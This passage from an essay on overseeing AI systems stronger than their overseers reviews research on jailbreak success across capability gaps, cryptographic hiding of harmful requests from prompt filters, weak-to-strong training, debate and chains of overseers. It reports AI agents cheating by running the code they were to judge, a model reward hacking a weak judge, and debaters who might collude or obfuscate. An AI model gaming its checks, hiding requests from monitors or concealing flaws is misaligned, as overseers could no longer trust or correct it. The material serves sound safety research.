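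Even if both claims hold, the conclusion is only about where the knowledge has to come from. Overseers could question the system, have a second copy criticise its work or read its activations with a probe. But a probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label code they don't understand. Developers would have to train the probe on simpler code and hope that it also worked on the code they couldn't label.

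### How attacks fail as the gap grows

Panfilov and colleagues measured how well weaker models can attack stronger ones. They ran more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries for each harmful request. They measured general ability by a model's score s on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and converted it to ln[s/(1 − s)]. The capability gap δ is the attacker's value minus the target's. Their median curve is

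ln [P / (1 − P)] = 1.73δ − 0.79,

where P is the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets the target to fulfil. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds 31 percent of the time. If the attacker scores 62 percent on the exam, like the strongest one in the study, and the target scores 90 percent, success falls to about 2 percent. Where δ was below −3.5, success never exceeded 20 percent in the experiments, a much looser limit than the 0.1 percent that the median curve gives there.

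To forecast how well human testers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8 percent on the exam. The formula gives such a person a success rate of 64 percent against a target that scores 80 percent, 30 percent against one that scores 90, 11 percent against one that scores 95 and less than 1 percent against one that scores 99. The forecast depends on the assumed score and on four attack methods. People also learn from one attack to the next, and new methods could change these rates.

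Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the forecast. They suspect that the three Llama 2 models refused too readily in general, and that the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had received training against attacks. Later Llama models fit the trend. Safety training can therefore matter more than general ability, at least for a while. Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their exam scores in subjects such as psychology than in science, which suggests that getting past a refusal depends more on persuasion than on scientific knowledge.

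Stronger targets resist attacks better, which is reassuring, but weaker examiners also find fewer of a target's weaknesses. The curve predicts that the target scoring 90 percent would resist the study's strongest attacker 98 percent of the time. If an attacker scoring 95 percent were released later, it would succeed against the same target 62 percent of the time, by the same curve. A developer who had tested the target only with the weaker attacker would have had little warning.

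In these experiments, a separate model that could recognise the harms judged whether each answer was harmful. The curve therefore measures how hard it is to get a strong model to reveal something it withholds, but not whether a weak examiner would recognise a harm that only the strong model can recognise.

### What cryptography rules out

Ball and colleagues proved that a weaker overseer sometimes cannot detect a harmful request. In their main proof, an attacker hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the faster prompt filter does not. The proof holds even if developers can query the model freely while building the filter, provided that the filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through.

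The puzzle relies on repeated squaring. Suppose we start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and the exponent can be replaced by its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. Cryptographers assume that when the primes are very large and the number of squarings is huge, nobody without the primes can finish much faster than by doing all the squarings in order.

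The attacker chooses the primes, takes the shortcut and uses the final number as a key to encrypt a harmful request. To disguise the encrypted request, the attacker has a text generator write an ordinary prompt, but replaces its random choices with the encrypted bits. For example, if two words are equally likely to come next, the next bit determines which one is used. Encrypted bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the bits from the words, does the squarings to get the key and decrypts the request.

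Two other versions of the proof cover filters with more computing time than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. Both versions rest on more basic assumptions. The first assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and the second assumes only that public-key encryption exists. But both require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

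All these proofs use artificial models. An ordinary language model trained on text has no built-in procedure for extracting hidden bits from a prompt and running a long computation to open them. The proofs also don't cover probes, because probes read a model's activations and the filters in the proofs can't see inside the model. The results are best taken as a warning against guarantees based only on a model's inputs and outputs, not as an estimate of how often a real filter will fail.

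Ball and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use an AI system that explains the world but pursues no goals as a guard that checks the plans of a more powerful system. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guard has to be as intelligent as the system it checks. One reason is that developers may want work done that the guard can evaluate but isn't built to carry out. With an equally capable guard, the strong system would also no longer be the only one with its knowledge.

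### Work that is easier to check than to do

Overseers don't need to be as capable as a system if they can check its work. A small program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that no person could have found. The grid software could come with a proof that it never disconnects more than a tenth of the customers at once, and the engineers would only need to understand that statement, not the code. But if they forgot to include hot weather in the conditions, the flaw could remain even though the proof was valid.

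*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from mathematics that doesn't come with such proofs. Models solved difficult open-ended problems and then checked their own steps, with human experts as the reference. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. A checker that approved every step would be correct exactly as often as the solver, so this result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

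Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of finding two networks with different structures. Anyone can draw one with three links and another with four. But a checker given two large networks with equal numbers of links may find it very hard to tell whether their structures differ. Similarly, a system could easily find one harmful plan while its overseers struggled to classify all the plans it might propose.

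Overseers have no exact check for most of what they care about. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that choosing outputs by an approximate judgment raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is right. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates that when a checker picks the best of many answers using scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, it achieves half the improvement of a perfect checker. In a simulation with 4,096 answers to choose from, the figure was 50.2 percent.

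That calculation assumes that the answers haven't been adapted to fool the checker. When a model is trained to raise its score from a fixed checker, the score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, checkers that are accurate, take few resources to run and stay reliable under such training exist today only in fields such as formal proofs, program execution and games.

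### Weak supervisors and strong students

If nobody can check the work reliably, a strong model might still learn the right lesson from flawed supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of human overseers. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the gap recovered,

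(S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy, and C is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If these are 60, 70 and 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor it recovered only about a quarter, but this rose to nearly 80 percent when training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent. That figure is the most discouraging because this task is the closest to real oversight, since developers use such predictions to train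 assistants.

Burns and colleagues expect the student to represent the task already, so the supervisor's labels only need to indicate which part of its knowledge to use. This fits the argument that oversight must draw on the stronger system. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the idea for small artificial networks. They assume that the strong network starts out knowing a limited set of directions that contains the right one, and they show that the weak labels are enough to find it.

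Selecting the weak teacher's labels more carefully can help. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether each of its labels was correct. In one test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 52.6 percent and the largest student scored 79.4 percent before training. The student scored 86.0 percent after training on randomly chosen labels, 87.1 percent after training on the labels rated most likely to be correct, and 87.0 percent after training on correct answers.

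By Burns and colleagues' measure, this student had recovered 78 percent of the gap before training, so most of the apparent success came from abilities it already had. The trust score also requires correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the form of the task changed. Engineers who can't grade code of the relevant difficulty would have to train the score on easier code, as with a probe.

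In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better weak-to-strong methods (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning older methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small models on a test of chat preferences. The Claude agents recovered 97 percent in five days. Several of their methods used the strong model's activations, or its predictions before training, to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust, so the overseen model again supplied much of the signal.

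The best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, but one of the agents' methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries. One agent, for example, ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the right answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, also warns that models' research ideas could become too hard for people to verify, which would be the same problem as with the grid software.

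Future systems may differ from these students in two important ways. They will probably be good at predicting human judgments, so they could learn to give the answer a supervisor would give, even when it is wrong. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but the supervisors were small models whose mistakes may be harder to imitate than people's. The students were also pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas future systems' knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to draw out.

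None of the experiments tested a student trying to hide its knowledge. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that even without deception, a strong model can become confidently wrong in its weak supervisor's blind spots, where the supervisor is least able to notice the errors.

### Making strong systems argue

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to give the strong system an incentive to disclose the information it has. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer, and a weaker judge decides which is right. One copy of the system could defend the grid software, and another could earn its reward by exposing the flaw. The engineers would then have to check only the lines in dispute.

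Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics. The model wrote solutions and also acted as their critic, while a smaller Gemini model judged. Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without debate, 74.7 percent with it and 77.3 percent when it trained on correct answers, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the difference between the first and last figures.

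The critic could also fool the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by being long-winded, so the researchers limited it to 150 words, which leaves very little room to explain a subtle flaw. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems by itself, so the experiment paired a fairly good overseer with a somewhat better system.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps by pairing stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate improved the judges' decisions in three of five pairings. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added almost nothing. The pattern is tentative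 with only five pairings, but it fits the dependence argument because judges improved only when the critic was better than they were at judging answers.

Debate seems to help people more consistently than it helps weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), volunteers chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Talking with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, right or wrong, didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

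The human result is encouraging because the volunteers' accuracy improved, but it was still low. They started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3 percent accuracy. An overseer who is wrong a third of the time can still provide a useful training signal, but shouldn't decide alone whether to switch on the grid software.

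Debate also assumes that the two sides compete. Two copies of the same system might cooperate to deceive the judge, and then neither would point out flaws in the other's argument. Even an honest debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, which spreads an error over so many plausible steps that nobody can locate it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical progress on this problem, with rules under which debate provably works. The proofs still assume a judge whose errors the debaters can't exploit.

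### A chain of overseers

Another approach is to divide a large capability gap into small steps. People oversee a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated when this works, using the Elo ratings known from chess. If the overseer's rating in a particular contest exceeds the other system's by a points, it wins with probability

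1 / (1 + 10^(−a/400)).

Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the strong system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the contest favours neither side. Overseeing it in a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 percent of the time and both succeed 6 percent of the time, so the chain is less likely to work than the single step.

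If the contest instead gives overseers an advantage worth 400 points, the whole chain succeeds 50 percent of the time with one step, 58 percent with two, and 52 percent with four. A chain therefore helps when overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, but too many steps reduce the benefit.

Engels and colleagues measured the advantage in four games. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for a version of Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape attempt. The debate rate is close to chance. The rates generally fell as the gap grew.

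The backdoor game most resembles the grid software case. More capable models won more often mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. That is mildly reassuring, though the programs were short and the models hid the backdoors only because a prompt told them to.

Training experiments also show mixed results for chains. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models helped on chess, where a single large step had worked badly, but barely helped on language tasks and didn't help at all on predicting preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that gains accumulated when each student became the next teacher. A chain makes the dependence less direct, because the knowledge comes from the system's slightly weaker predecessor. But if one of these predecessors conceals something, every later step depends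 on an untrustworthy overseer. The calculation by Engels and colleagues leaves this out, because it treats the steps as independent.

### Keeping knowledge from the strong system

Developers could also filter the strong system's training data to withhold some knowledge from it. This may help most against concealment. A system that has never read how its developers monitor AI systems would have more trouble hiding the flaw in the grid software, even if the engineers still couldn't follow the code.

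But filtering can't directly remove a capability that only the strong system has, because nobody has written documents that teach it. Developers could only withhold the knowledge it builds on, such as electrical engineering and programming, but the system needs that knowledge for its work. A strong system might also work out missing knowledge from what remains, as the filtered protein models partly did when they improved on viral proteins they had never seen. It could learn about monitoring by watching how its developers respond to its behaviour.
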